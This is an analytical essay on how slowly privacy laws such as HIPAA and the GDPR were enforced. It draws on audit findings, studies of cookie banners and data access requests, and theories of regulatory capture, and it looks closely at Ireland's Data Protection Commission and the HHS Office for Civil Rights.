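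The European Commission fined Google over its Android system in July 2018, and the EU's highest court dismissed Google's last appeal in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *EU top court dismisses Google fight against record €4.1bn EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google's parent company had already provided bank guarantees for the full amount, which did not shorten the litigation but meant the Commission did not have to worry about collecting the fine. In Ireland, by contrast, the authority has no security for the €4 billion under appeal.

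Making companies pay before their appeals are decided has drawbacks too. The chipmaker Intel paid a €1.06 billion competition fine in 2009, and an EU court annulled most of the decision in 2022. The Commission had to return the money, and Intel claimed a further €593 million in interest. Small companies are in a worse position than large ones. A bank will guarantee a large company's fine for a modest fee, but a small company may go bankrupt over a fine that a court would have cancelled. To address this, the French rule lets a judge suspend payment where it would do serious harm.

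Spain and Italy discourage appeals by discounting fines. In Spain, a company can cut its fine by up to 40% if it admits responsibility, pays early and gives up its right to appeal to the authority. In Italy, it can end the case by paying half the fine before the deadline to appeal. These discounts bring money in quickly and suit the thousands of small fines that Spain imposes. They also put pressure on companies with a good defence to pay, since paying 60% of a €5,000 fine costs less than hiring a lawyer to contest it.

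## What outside audits found behind the enforcement figures

Only evidence from outside a regulator's own files can show whether a low number of fines reflects good compliance. The best evidence comes from people who examined organisations' conduct without waiting for a complaint. For HIPAA, these were mainly auditors from the HHS Office of Inspector General, which checks the work of the department's other offices. For the GDPR, they were mostly academic researchers, who tested websites and sent companies requests for data.

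### Hospital security, 2008–2011

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which enforced the Security Rule until July 2009, relied on complaints. In October 2008, three and a half years after the rule's compliance date, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nationwide Review of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that the agency handled complaints well but had no effective way to tell whether organisations were complying. The agency had not yet carried out any compliance reviews, according to Health Data Management's *HHS Cops*, a trade press report. It rejected the findings, arguing that its complaint-driven process had furthered voluntary compliance, although its complaint files could not show whether compliance had improved. It did agree to write procedures for reviews.

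Around the same time, the Medicare agency reviewed ten organisations, which it chose because of complaints, press reports or referrals from OCR. Its *HIPAA Compliance Review Analysis and Summary of Results* reports that some had never assessed the risks to their electronic patient data, and that many of the others had done so before the rule took effect and never updated the work. Ten organisations already under suspicion can't show how common these faults were. But the summary also quotes a 2008 industry survey in which only 38% of health care providers said they had an accurate inventory of where they stored patient data, and the rest could hardly have assessed their risks fully without one.

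The HHS Office of Inspector General then audited seven hospitals around the country. Its 2011 *Nationwide Rollup Review of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* reports 151 weaknesses, about 22 per hospital, and rates 124 of them as high-impact. Four hospitals protected their wireless networks with an encryption method that experts had already discredited, and two others used a stronger but still weak one. At some hospitals, outsiders or employees could have accessed patients' data without the hospital knowing, and someone had done so at one hospital.

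OCR, which had taken over the Security Rule by then, warned against drawing conclusions about all organisations from a small sample of narrow audits. Seven hospitals are too few to estimate how common a fault is, but they can be enough to show that it isn't rare. If the seven were a random sample, finding weak wireless encryption at six of them would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 48% of all hospitals had it. The calculation doesn't hold if the auditors picked hospitals they expected to be weak.

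A weakness is also not always a violation, because the Security Rule requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards. In the M.D. Anderson case, a court later found that a hospital had met the encryption requirement even though three of its lost devices were unencrypted. Some of the 151 weaknesses might therefore not have supported a fine, but the total is still hard to reconcile with the Medicare agency's view that complaints were bringing about compliance.

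### OCR's audit programme

The HITECH Act has required periodic audits since February 2010. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Did Not Meet All Federal Requirements*, published in 2013, found that OCR had not set priorities or controls for these audits and that its investigation files lacked documents needed to support key decisions. The report covered July 2009 to May 2011, when OCR kept its complaint-driven approach, according to Mondaq's *OCR Out of Compliance*. OCR generally agreed with the recommendations but said that Congress had given it no money for a permanent audit programme.

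| Round | Organisations | What OCR checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 (pilot) | 115 | Privacy, security and breach notification | Most difficulty with the Security Rule; small organisations struggled in all three areas |
| 2016–2017 | 207 | At most 8 of the 180 requirements in OCR's audit protocol | Serious problems at more than 70 organisations |
| 2024–2025 | 50 planned | Security Rule provisions most relevant to hacking and ransomware | Industry report promised |

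The pilot's findings come from OCR's reply to the 2013 report, which the Workplace Privacy Report summarises.

In the 2016–2017 round, auditors reviewed documents that organisations sent in. OCR had also planned a smaller number of full on-site audits, but never held them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) lists the eight requirements OCR tested: three on privacy, three on breach notices, and two on security (risk analysis and risk management). No single audit covered all eight. OCR chose the two security requirements because organisations had struggled with them in the pilot. It tested none of the physical and technical safeguards, such as controls on who can enter a server room or log in to a patient database.

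Even this narrow test found that many organisations had made "negligible efforts to comply" and about a third had serious problems. Participation was voluntary, which probably made the results look better than the industry as a whole. OCR did not require anyone to fix the problems, and it opened compliance reviews of only three of the 70 or more serious cases. Its penalty count for those years therefore reflects its decision not to pursue violations it knew about, as well as the difficulty of finding them.

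OCR said it did not insist on corrections because organisations may choose to pay a penalty instead of signing a corrective plan, it lacked the staff to negotiate with every organisation that had faults, and compulsory corrections could discourage organisations from taking part. The inspector general replied that organisations that pay a penalty must still comply. OCR's point about staff is stronger, since the more than 70 serious cases would have been a heavy load for an office that obtained only 13 payments in its busiest year of that period. But a warning that unrepaired faults could lead to an investigation would have taken very little staff time, and the inspector general suggested one for future audits.

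In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on timely corrections as unimplemented and the other three as implemented, including the one to test physical and technical safeguards.

OCR conducted no audits from 2018 to 2023, and it told Congress that it began none in 2024 because it lacked money. Yet the HHS web page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program*, last reviewed on 31 December 2024, says that OCR "has initiated" the 2024–2025 round of 50 organisations. Both statements could be true if OCR had announced the round by the end of the year but not started any individual audits. The inspector general has closed the recommendation on safeguards, which suggests that OCR has since widened its tests but doesn't show how many organisations it has audited. Even if all 50 audits took place, the three rounds would cover 372 organisations in about fifteen years. In 2024 alone,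 OCR opened 663 compliance reviews because of large breach reports.

### What complaints miss

Patients complain about what they can see. The HHS Office for Civil Rights lists the five most common issues in the complaints it resolved in 2024:

| Issue | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Improper use or disclosure of patient information | 660 |
| Access to one's own records | 541 |
| General safeguards | 481 |
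| Administrative safeguards under the Security Rule | 147 |
| Missing notice of a breach | 122 |

Security Rule safeguards make up 8% of this list, although the pilot audits found that organisations had more difficulty with the Security Rule than with the other rules. Patients notice when a clinic refuses to hand over a file or a neighbour learns of a diagnosis, but they can't tell that a hospital's wireless encryption is out of date or that it has never analysed its risks. A regulator that follows complaints will therefore spend most of its time outside the area where audits find the most faults.

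Compulsory breach reports fill part of this gap. In 2024, OCR obtained corrective action in 84% of the compliance reviews it closed, nearly all of which began with a breach report, compared with 48% of the complaints it investigated. But organisations report a breach only after data has leaked, and only if they notice. The auditors found that intruders could have entered some hospitals' systems undetected, so breach reports can miss cases too.

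The GDPR relies on individuals in a similar way, because many violations come to light only when someone tries to use a legal right. Potter, Corren and colleagues (2023), in *The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality*, reviewed 201 studies, news reports and other sources and found that people rarely use these rights. In one survey, about 40% of people said before the GDPR took effect that they would definitely use the right to have data deleted, but only about 15% had done so one to two years later. Some companies reported no requests for access to data in a year, so complaints could not reveal whether they would have ignored such requests.

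### Consent banners

Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* that official reviews of the law rely on partial figures, such as counts of regulators' actions, which are weak evidence of how it works in practice. Cookie banners allow a more direct test, since anyone can inspect them. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and advertisers use some of them to follow people from site to site. EU law requires consent for these tracking cookies, and refusing should be as easy as accepting.

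Companies added cookie banners quickly. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) tracked 3,674 websites through 2018 and found that the share with a banner rose from 38.9% to 61.9% in May, the month the law took effect and four months before the first fine. The study did not assess whether the banners were lawful.

Lawful banners took much longer to spread. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed old versions of 11,364 websites in 30 countries from two web archives and used software to read the banners. Of the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, 73 (2.9%) offered both an accept and a reject option in September 2018, and 760 (30.7%) did in September 2024, so about seven in ten still failed the test more than six years after the compliance date. Most of the growth came in two bursts, one in 2022 and one starting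 in December 2023.

The level is less certain than the trend. In a manual check, the method caught only 53% of the banners that a person could find, and the archives had saved the pages from American addresses, where some sites show no banner. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) reports that European visitors could opt out of 94.9% of the banners on EU websites, a far higher figure. That study used different sites and a looser standard, which counts ways of opting out other than a plain reject button. A regulator could quote either figure, depending on how it defined compliance.

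The archive study also allows a comparison between cookie enforcement and banners in each country:

| Country | Banners followed | Share with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases found | Fines in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 66 | 61% | 15 | None listed |
| Spain | 148 | 43% | 74 | €37.0 million |
| Slovakia | 124 | 43% | None | – |
| France | 81 | 42% | 43 | €645.3 million |
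| Ireland | 114 | 40% | 4 | €225.0 million |
| Poland | 163 | 20% | 2 | €40,000 |
| Lithuania | 92 | 14% | None | – |

Fines are a poor guide to compliance here. Denmark has the best banners and no listed fines, and Slovakia's banners match Spain's although it has no recorded cases. Lithuania also has no cases, and its banners are the worst in the table. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement in one country can improve websites in another. Google, for example, changed its banner across the EU after a French penalty. Their case counts are also rough, because they searched a database of decisions for the word "cookie". Ireland's €225 million equals its fine on WhatsApp, which concerned how the company informed its users, so the search probably picked up a case that had little to do with banners.

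Across 23 countries, the share of banners with a reject option had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cookie cases and 0.62 with whether the regulator had published guidance (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). France's history suggests that punishment had more effect than guidance, despite guidance's stronger correlation, which may arise simply because countries that publish guidance care more about privacy. Little changed in France after the regulator issued its recommendation in January 2020, or when its grace period ended in March 2021. On 31 December 2021, it penalised Google and Facebook for making refusal harder than acceptance. The number of French sites that passed the test then rose by 16% by March 2022 and by a further 22% by September. One of the study's authors works for the French regulator, but others can easily check the timing.

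Private complaints also had an effect. In May 2021, after contacting the owners, noyb filed complaints against 500 websites that used OneTrust's banner software. By August, 42% of the sites had fixed the problem. A count of fines would not include this pressure or its results.

A reject button does not always prevent marketing cookies. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) counted cookies on 602 websites and found an average of 12.8 after the visitor refused and 12.7 before the visitor made a choice. Marketing cookies made up 17% of the total before any choice, 34% after acceptance and 13% after refusal. Sites therefore averaged about 1.7 marketing cookies after a refusal, and possibly more, since the researchers could not classify about half of the cookies. Because these are averages, a minority of sites may account for most of the marketing cookies.

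Audits that test one site at a time miss some tracking. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) accepted cookies on the first half of the 20,000 most popular websites, then visited the second half. Trackers still received cookies from the first group while the browser was on sites in the second, even before it had responded to those sites' cookie banners. Apps may have changed less than websites. *SoK* (2023), a review of earlier research, found some evidence that after 2018 fewer websites set cookies before getting consent, but no significant change in tracking by apps.

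### Answers to access requests

The GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, and researchers can test compliance by making requests. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), a study of American companies that trade in personal data, lists earlier European tests, some with only about 25 requests and one with 317. Organisations answered 55% and 77% of requests in two tests from 2016, when an older directive applied, and 57% and 93% in two from 2021. In a test that ran from 2015 to 2019, spanning the GDPR's start in 2018, they answered between 77% and 83% of about 220 requests. The tests covered different kinds of organisation, so they don't form a time series, but they show no clear improvement after 2018.

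Apps may also answer a request for a user's data without supplying all of it. *RADS-Checker* (2024) tested apps from two Android app stores and found that fewer than 20% actually supplied a copy of the user's data. More than half of the apps that took requests by email or web form never replied. The researchers also compared the copies with the data the apps collected while running. In one of the stores, only 2.9% of apps gave a complete copy.

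noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* reports that companies failed to answer 83.5% of access requests properly. The figure comes from 121 cases, according to CADE's *NOYB analysis finds most data access requests under GDPR not properly handled*, so it amounts to 101 failures. Because noyb brings complaints for a living, its cases are likely to include more bad answers than a random sample would. It is on safer ground with Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, whose own figures for 2022 show that it granted none of the access and deletion requests it received.

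## Theories of weak enforcement and the tests for capture

Auditors found many violations that regulators did not punish. Scholars have proposed explanations since the 1950s, and these make different predictions about a law's first ten years.

### The ageing commission

In the oldest of these theories, enforcement weakens late in an agency's life. Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes a life cycle for American regulatory commissions. A reform movement wins a law over an industry's resistance, and the new commission starts out in a crusading spirit, though it has little experience and courts have not yet tested its powers. The public then loses interest, but the industry does not. *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) summarises the later stages, in which an ageing agency grows rigid, loses general political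 support and is eventually captured. The theory therefore implies that enforcement is most vigorous in a law's first decade.

The idea is older than Bernstein's work. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by an interested observer.

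HIPAA enforcement increased over time, contrary to Bernstein's theory. OCR obtained nearly twice as many payments in 2024 alone as in the law's first decade. Counting the agency's age instead of the law's could explain OCR's slow start, since the office had enforced civil rights law for decades before HIPAA. It would not explain why the FTC, which was about 85 years old when COPPA became binding, obtained its first penalties within a year.

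Bernstein knew the evidence was thin, and complained in *The Regulatory Process* (1961) that scholars had hardly studied how agencies make policy. Weingast's *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (1978) later tested the life cycle on the budgets of American regulators of consumer products, workplaces, trade, food and drugs, and nuclear power. Weingast reasoned that helping a scattered public costs an agency more than helping an organised industry, so appropriations should show whom Congress wanted it to serve. The results, which he called tentative, counted against the life cycle, because captured agencies could recover. His own model, in which an agency's zeal rises and falls with voters' interest in the issue, fitted every case except the Food and Drug Administration, which none of the theories explained.

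Weingast's version fits HIPAA better, since enforcement increased after Congress returned to the subject in 2009. The fit is loose, though, because Congress passed the HITECH Act as part of an economic stimulus package, and no mass movement for medical privacy had demanded it.

### Regulation that the industry wanted

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler did not expect even young agencies to enforce rules vigorously. His central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit. An industry can gain subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules that hamper substitute products, and legally enforced prices. The public loses more than the industry gains, but voting on every such measure would take citizens far too much time, so they leave the details to representatives whom they seldom check.

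His evidence came from the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where the average rail haul was longer, so trucks threatened the railways less. Together with road quality, these factors explained half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

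If Stigler is right, a new law should suit its industry from the compliance date, so no decline would be needed to explain weak enforcement in the first decade. But he was explaining rules that keep competitors out, and treated burdensome regulation as the exception. HIPAA is a mixture, because its common standards for electronic records promised to save the health industry money, but its privacy duties did not.

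His theory also does not predict that the largest companies do best. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market, and cited American oil import quotas, which in 1959 equalled 11.4% of daily input for the smallest refineries and 3.8% for the largest. COPPA penalties instead favored big sites, which paid far less per child.

Stigler's best-known sentence claims too much, according to a ProMarket essay that otherwise values his article. Carpenter and Moss object more to his method of inferring a law's purpose from its effects. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will always find some. Weingast noted that an agency favouring its industry at one moment fits both Stigler's theory and Bernstein's, so only the agency's whole history can distinguish the two theories.

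### Why a regulator might fine rarely and still succeed

Under two other theories, a short list of fines may be a sign of good enforcement. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite noted that American regulation was often ineffective although its tone was more adversarial than elsewhere, and they argued for combining persuasion with sanctions. In their pyramid, the regulator starts with advice and escalates to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence only for those who refuse to cooperate. They also wanted public interest groups to take part in regulation, a role that noyb has partly taken for itself under the GDPR.

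In its first decade, a responsive regulator should impose few fines, nearly all of them on organisations that had ignored advice. OCR's first five years fail that test because it never escalated a case to a fine. The later penalties on the Maryland dentist and the Oregon university, which had both received advice first, look much more consistent with the pyramid.

Winston Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988) examines why companies complied with US Environmental Protection Agency rules much of the time, even though the agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the penalties were small next to the cost of compliance. Harrington's explanation was that a regulator can sort companies into two groups by their past behaviour and treat the groups differently.

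Suppose that obeying a rule costs a company €7,000 a year and the law caps the fine at €10,000. Each year, the regulator inspects a company in the relaxed group with a probability of 10%. A company caught violating the rule there pays no fine but moves to the strict group, where the probability of inspection is 50% and the fine for every detected violation is €10,000. A company in the strict group returns to the relaxed group if it passes an inspection.

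A company in the strict group expects to pay €5,000 for a year's violation, less than the €7,000 it would save. But obeying gives it an even chance of moving to the relaxed group the next year. If each year's money counts for 10% less than the previous year's, all future costs come to about €20,800 for a company starting in the strict group and €9,800 for one starting in the relaxed group. An even chance of saving that difference next year is worth about €4,900 now. A company that violates loses this chance, which brings the total cost of violation to €9,900. Obeying costs only €7,000, so the company obeys.

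In the relaxed group, the company goes back to violating. Over time it spends one year in six in the strict group, so a sixth of companies obey at any moment, and the regulator never collects a fine. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly, it would inspect one company in six each year. The expected fine would be €1,667, and no company would obey.

Raymond (1999), in a paper also titled *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result depends heavily on all firms being identical and their compliance costs being known, and need not hold otherwise. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved laboratory participants between two such groups and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. They attributed the difference to people's limited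 ability to calculate. *Regulatory dealing* offers another solution to the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some contexts in exchange for better compliance in others.

Both explanations require the regulator to keep track of organisations' past compliance. If OCR had worked as Harrington describes, it would have scrutinised organisations more closely after a bad audit, but almost none of those that did badly in the 2016–2017 audits faced closer scrutiny.

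### What a claim of capture has to show

Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article. People now apply the phrase to almost any regulator that disappoints them. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard. Anyone alleging capture must first state what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to refute. They must then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry. Finally, they must show that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

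Showing that an industry had a motive does not satisfy the third part. Carpenter and Moss compare such a motive to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would give detectives a reason to investigate the son but not grounds to convict him. They apply the same rule to what they call cultural capture, where officials come to think as the industry does. This counts as capture only if companies deliberately worked to bring it about.

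Two of their distinctions matter for technology laws. Early theorists worried about companies that obtain regulation to shut out rivals. Corrosive capture instead weakens rules or their enforcement to spare companies the cost of complying. Capture also varies in degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a regulation's benefits, but the public is still better off than without it, so evidence of capture is not automatically a reason to repeal the law.

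*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls this standard exceptionally demanding because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss think the old US Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a proven case. Stigler said it had not admitted one new trunk airline since 1938, but Carpenter and Moss still find proof of the industry's role elusive. They accept that they may miss some real capture because they believe false accusations are currently more common. Outsiders can rarely see what passes between a company and a regulator, so a failure to prove capture does not show that it was absent.

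The rival explanations leave different traces, which the table sets out.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of money | Growing backlogs; refused budget requests; more cases some years after an increase | Lenient decisions in cases that staff had already investigated fully |
| Lack of legal power | Requests for new powers; fines soon after the legislature grants them | Other regulators fining the same conduct under the same law |
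| Sincere advice-first policy | A published policy; tougher treatment after a refusal | Repeated advice to the same violator |
| Capture | Industry contacts followed by a change of position; gentler treatment of the companies that lobbied | Equal leniency toward organisations with no influence |

Sabatier (1977), in *Regulatory Policy-Making*, proposes a scale for agencies that runs from self-regulation by the industry to aggressive enforcement. An agency's position depends on its stated goals, the rules it writes, and how it applies them to individual cases, including how often it grants exceptions and how it treats companies that refuse to comply. Agencies at one end conciliate endlessly, while those at the other readily go to court. The scale measures how lenient an agency is but not why, so it can establish the second part of the capture standard but not the third.

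### Ireland's Data Protection Commission

Critics have accused Ireland's authority of capture more often than any other under the GDPR. In May 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, reported that the European Data Protection Board had overruled 75% of the Irish authority's decisions in major EU cases. The Board had adopted only eleven binding decisions, for all countries, by that November, so even if every one had overruled Ireland, the 75% would describe at most fourteen cases. By then the Irish authority had circulated 382 draft decisions, and the Board had overruled less than 3% of them. This lower rate is not very reassuring, because most drafts concerned minor matters and the disputes concerned the largest platforms.

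The substance of the Board's changes is better evidence than their frequency. The dispute over Facebook's advertising raised the fine at least fivefold. The draft decision on WhatsApp's privacy notices proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the final fine was €225 million. Ireland proposed stopping Meta's transfers of data to the United States without a fine, but other authorities insisted on one, and the result was the €1.2 billion fine.

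If the public interest is the GDPR as most of Europe's authorities read it, these drafts departed from it in the companies' favour. The Irish authority disputes that standard. In January 2023 it pointed out that most authorities had not objected to its Facebook draft, and it accused the Board of overreaching by ordering a further investigation. It sued to annul that order, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025. The Board has also made France's authority raise its fine on the hotel group Accor, so such a correction alone does not show that a regulator is captured.

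Shortage of money explains part of the Irish record. For 2020 the authority asked for an increase of €5.9 million and received €1.6 million, which gave it a budget of €16.9 million to supervise most of the world's largest platforms. The shortage could well explain why a draft took 38 months. It can't explain the size of the fine in the draft, since proposing a large fine takes no more staff than proposing a small one. Lack of legal power can't explain it either, because Ireland imposed the higher fines under the same law as soon as the Board required them.

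The authority also settles many complaints amicably, including 83% of the cross-border complaints it concluded, by ICCL's calculation. Irish law allows these settlements and then treats the complaint as withdrawn, so nobody decides whether the company broke the law. For a user who only wants a copy of their data, this is quicker and probably better than a formal inquiry. But it is a poor way to deal with a company's repeated conduct, because each settlement removes evidence of a pattern. ICCL found that most of the complaints were about the same few platforms, which might show a pattern or might only reflect how many users they have.

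The case for the industry's role begins with Ireland's dependence on the multinationals based there. Ten corporate groups, not all of them technology firms, pay more than half of the country's corporation tax. The government also fought until 2024 against a European order to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. It sets the authority's budget and chooses its commissioners. These facts show a motive, but more for the state than for the authority. noyb comes closer to showing actual influence with its claim that Facebook and the authority held ten meetings before the GDPR took effect, when the company was preparing to rely on its contract with users. But regulators commonly meet companies before a law takes effect, so the meetings would be proof only if minutes or drafts showed that the authority changed its mind.

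In September 2025 the government named Niamh Sweeney, a former lobbyist for Meta, as one of the authority's three commissioners. ICCL complained to the European Commission that the choice undermined the authority's independence, and noyb was equally critical. The government said she was chosen through an open competition. Her appointment can't explain drafts that the authority wrote between 2020 and 2022, but it could affect future cases. The case over Facebook's data warehouse offers an unusually clear test, because the upper limit for the fine in the authority's draft, €430 million, is already public. If the final fine is far lower and the authority gives thin reasons, there would be solid grounds for suspicion of the appointment.

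The authority usually answers its critics by citing its total fines, which it put at two thirds of the European total for 2022. That was a weak answer for that year, since the Board had pushed several of the largest fines upward. It is a better answer now, because Ireland imposed €1.18 billion in fines in 2024 and 2025, when the Board issued no binding decisions, and fined Google in 2026. Perhaps the authority had learned what its colleagues would accept, or perhaps the new leadership from 2024 took a different view. The change is some evidence against capture, since a captured regulator could have kept making the others outvote it.

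The major cases up to 2023 meet the second part of the standard but not the third. Slow work by an underfunded office and a cautious reading of the law that happened to suit the platforms explain the record at least as well as capture does. Weak capture remains possible for the early years, mainly through a government that had its own reasons to keep the platforms satisfied.

### OCR

For OCR, the HIPAA rules can serve as the measure of the public interest, and the audits show how far many organisations fell short of them. The evidence of a shift toward the industry is weaker than in Ireland, because enforcement began with advice and became somewhat tougher. The clearest move toward the industry came in August 2002, before the compliance date, when HHS dropped a requirement that providers obtain patients' consent before using their data for treatment or payment. Health care companies had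 lobbied for the change, but they had a reasonable argument. Under the requirement, a pharmacist could not have prepared a prescription that a doctor phoned in for a new patient until the patient had come in and signed.

The industry's praise after 2003 for OCR's leniency shows that the industry benefited, but that isn't enough to establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard. OCR's choices also have other documented causes, including its own procedural rules, the low original penalty caps and, later, the loss of staff.

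Capture is therefore not proven for OCR, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the Irish authority. OCR's policy of giving advice was probably sincere, though incomplete before 2008. Lack of staff convincingly explains the small number of fines in recent years, but not OCR's failure to warn the worst performers in its 2016–2017 audits.

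## Which conditions predict slow enforcement

Outsiders can seldom observe why officials at OCR or the Irish authority were lenient. They can observe the conditions under which those officials worked, and a legislature can observe most of them before a law takes effect. Seven such conditions run through the histories above, and each could plausibly slow enforcement:

- Budget per regulated party: a regulator with little money for each organisation it supervises can investigate only a few.
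- Penalty powers at the compliance date: a regulator without a procedure for fines can only advise.
- Detection channel: if neither victims nor inspectors can see violations, cases start late or never.
- Number of independent enforcers: where only one body may act, nothing happens unless it does.
- Advice-first policy: a regulator that always tries correction first postpones its first penalty on purpose.
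- Economic ties to the regulated industry: a government that depends on an industry's taxes and jobs may hesitate to punish it.
- Exposure to appeal: a regulator that expects years in court may take on fewer cases, or spend longer preparing each one.

### Seven enforcement records side by side

A "yes" in the table marks a condition that should make enforcement quicker, so the slow laws should have more of the "no" marks.

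| Law | Lag in months | Ample budget per party | Powers ready | Violations easy to find | Several enforcers | No advice-first policy | Weak ties to industry | Little exposure to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Austria | under 4 | no | yes | partly | partly | partly | yes | no |
| COPPA | 12 | no | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Digital Markets Act | 13 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | partly |
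| GDPR, Ireland | about 24 | no | yes | partly | partly | no | no | no |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 63 | no | no | no | no | no | yes | partly |
| Illinois biometric law | 90 | – | partly | no | yes | – | yes | no |
| Texas biometric law | 274 | no | yes | no | no | ? | yes | ? |

The GDPR rows are marked "partly" for several enforcers because of the lead-authority system. Austria's data protection act directs the authority to prefer warnings for first violations, and the FTC sent warning letters before it sued anyone under COPPA. Victims enforce the Illinois law themselves, so two columns don't apply to it. Texas went twenty years without a case, so there is little evidence of what the attorney general's policy was.

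Slow enforcement goes fairly closely with two conditions, violations that are hard to find and a regulator that gives advice before penalties. The three laws whose violations were hard to find were the three slowest to be enforced. Among the five laws with an active regulator, the two with an advice-first policy were the slowest. Budget is a weaker predictor, since Austria's authority and the FTC's small COPPA team both acted quickly. Having enforcement powers ready did not help in Texas, where the attorney general could have sued from the first day.

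Seven laws are weak evidence about which conditions predict slow enforcement. Suppose none of the conditions matters and each column has three "no" marks in random places. There are 35 ways to place three marks among seven laws, so any one column would match the three slowest laws one time in 35. With seven columns, the chance that at least one matches is about 18%. Whoever assigns the marks also already knows the lags, which can bias the doubtful ones. In Illinois, for instance, employees can see the scanner that reads their fingerprints, so that row could be marked "partly", which would break the match. A statistical model would not help, because a model with as many conditions as cases can fit any set of lags perfectly.

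The lag before an authority's first fine also depends on its easiest case. Austria's first fine was for a camera visible from the pavement. Ireland's first, in spring 2020, was €75,000 for Tusla, the state's child and family agency. Its first fine on a big platform came six months later, and the Google location case took about six years from the start of the inquiry. An authority can issue its first fine quickly and still take years over violations that happen on a company's servers.

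### The same law in different countries

Comparing countries under the GDPR provides more cases governed by the same legal text. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), a study of web traffic, lists the first publicly recorded enforcement action in 22 countries, the latest in September 2019. Eighteen of these actions had a published fine, and the median time to a fine was between ten and eleven months after the compliance date. Portugal fined a hospital €400,000 in under seven months, while Latvia took fifteen months to impose a €7,000 fine. Ireland is not on the list because its first fine came later.

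A large budget did not guarantee an early fine. The *2020 DPA Report* (2020), from the browser company Brave, describes the British authority as by far the biggest and most expensive in Europe. By July 2019 that authority had only announced an intention to fine British Airways, whereas Bulgaria and Portugal had both issued fines before the end of 2018. Germany, however, had both a large budget and an early fine, in November 2018. Its eighteen authorities had a combined budget of €94.8 million in 2021, the highest in the EU, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

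Stated policy did no better as a predictor. *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, a conference draft whose published version is *Varieties of enforcement strategies post-GDPR* (2024), surveyed 18 authorities. It scored each one on how widely it looks for violations and how readily it punishes them, for example whether it gives companies a second chance before a fine. Setting those scores beside the dates of first actions gives a rough test:

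| Declared readiness to punish | Authorities with a recorded first action | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Czech Republic, Poland, Britain, Latvia, Cyprus | 13.5 months |
| Medium or high | Austria, Hungary, Belgium, Netherlands, Romania | 12 months |

A six-week difference between groups of five is negligible. Four more authorities that described themselves as fairly strict (Slovenia, Slovakia, Estonia and Iceland) have no recorded action in the dataset. Slovenia's authority could not issue GDPR fines until 2023, so at least one of the four was strict only in intention. The survey also took place after most of these first actions, and authorities may have changed their policies in between.

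### Budgets, staff and fines

Authorities blame a lack of money. In research for a 2014 report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), most of the authorities covered said they had too little money and too few staff, and the agency concluded that this limited their ability to punish violations. The complaints continued under the GDPR. In figures from around 2021 that Alston & Bird summarises, 18% of authorities considered their budget sufficient and 14% considered their staffing sufficient. Almost any public body would say the same, so these surveys are weak evidence that more money would bring more fines.

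Technical specialists are a better indicator of whether an authority can take on a platform. Brave counted 305 of them across Europe's data protection authorities in 2020. Only six national authorities had more than ten, and seven had two or fewer. The total had not grown a year later, when ICCL's *2021 DPA report* (2021) put specialists at 9.7% of 3,014 full-time staff, or about 292 people. Ireland's authority was among the best equipped, with 21 technical enforcement posts by Brave's count, but ICCL found that 98% of the major cases referred to it were still undecided. Ireland had far more of those cases than any other country, so 21 specialists may still have been too few.

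*The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020), an early statistical study, analyses the size of fines in 294 decisions from a law firm's online archive, about 73% of its entries in September 2020. The GDPR articles cited in each decision explained 14% of the variation. Adding the year, the country and the type of organisation raised this to 51%. The type of organisation had no significant effect, so nearly all the improvement came from year and country.

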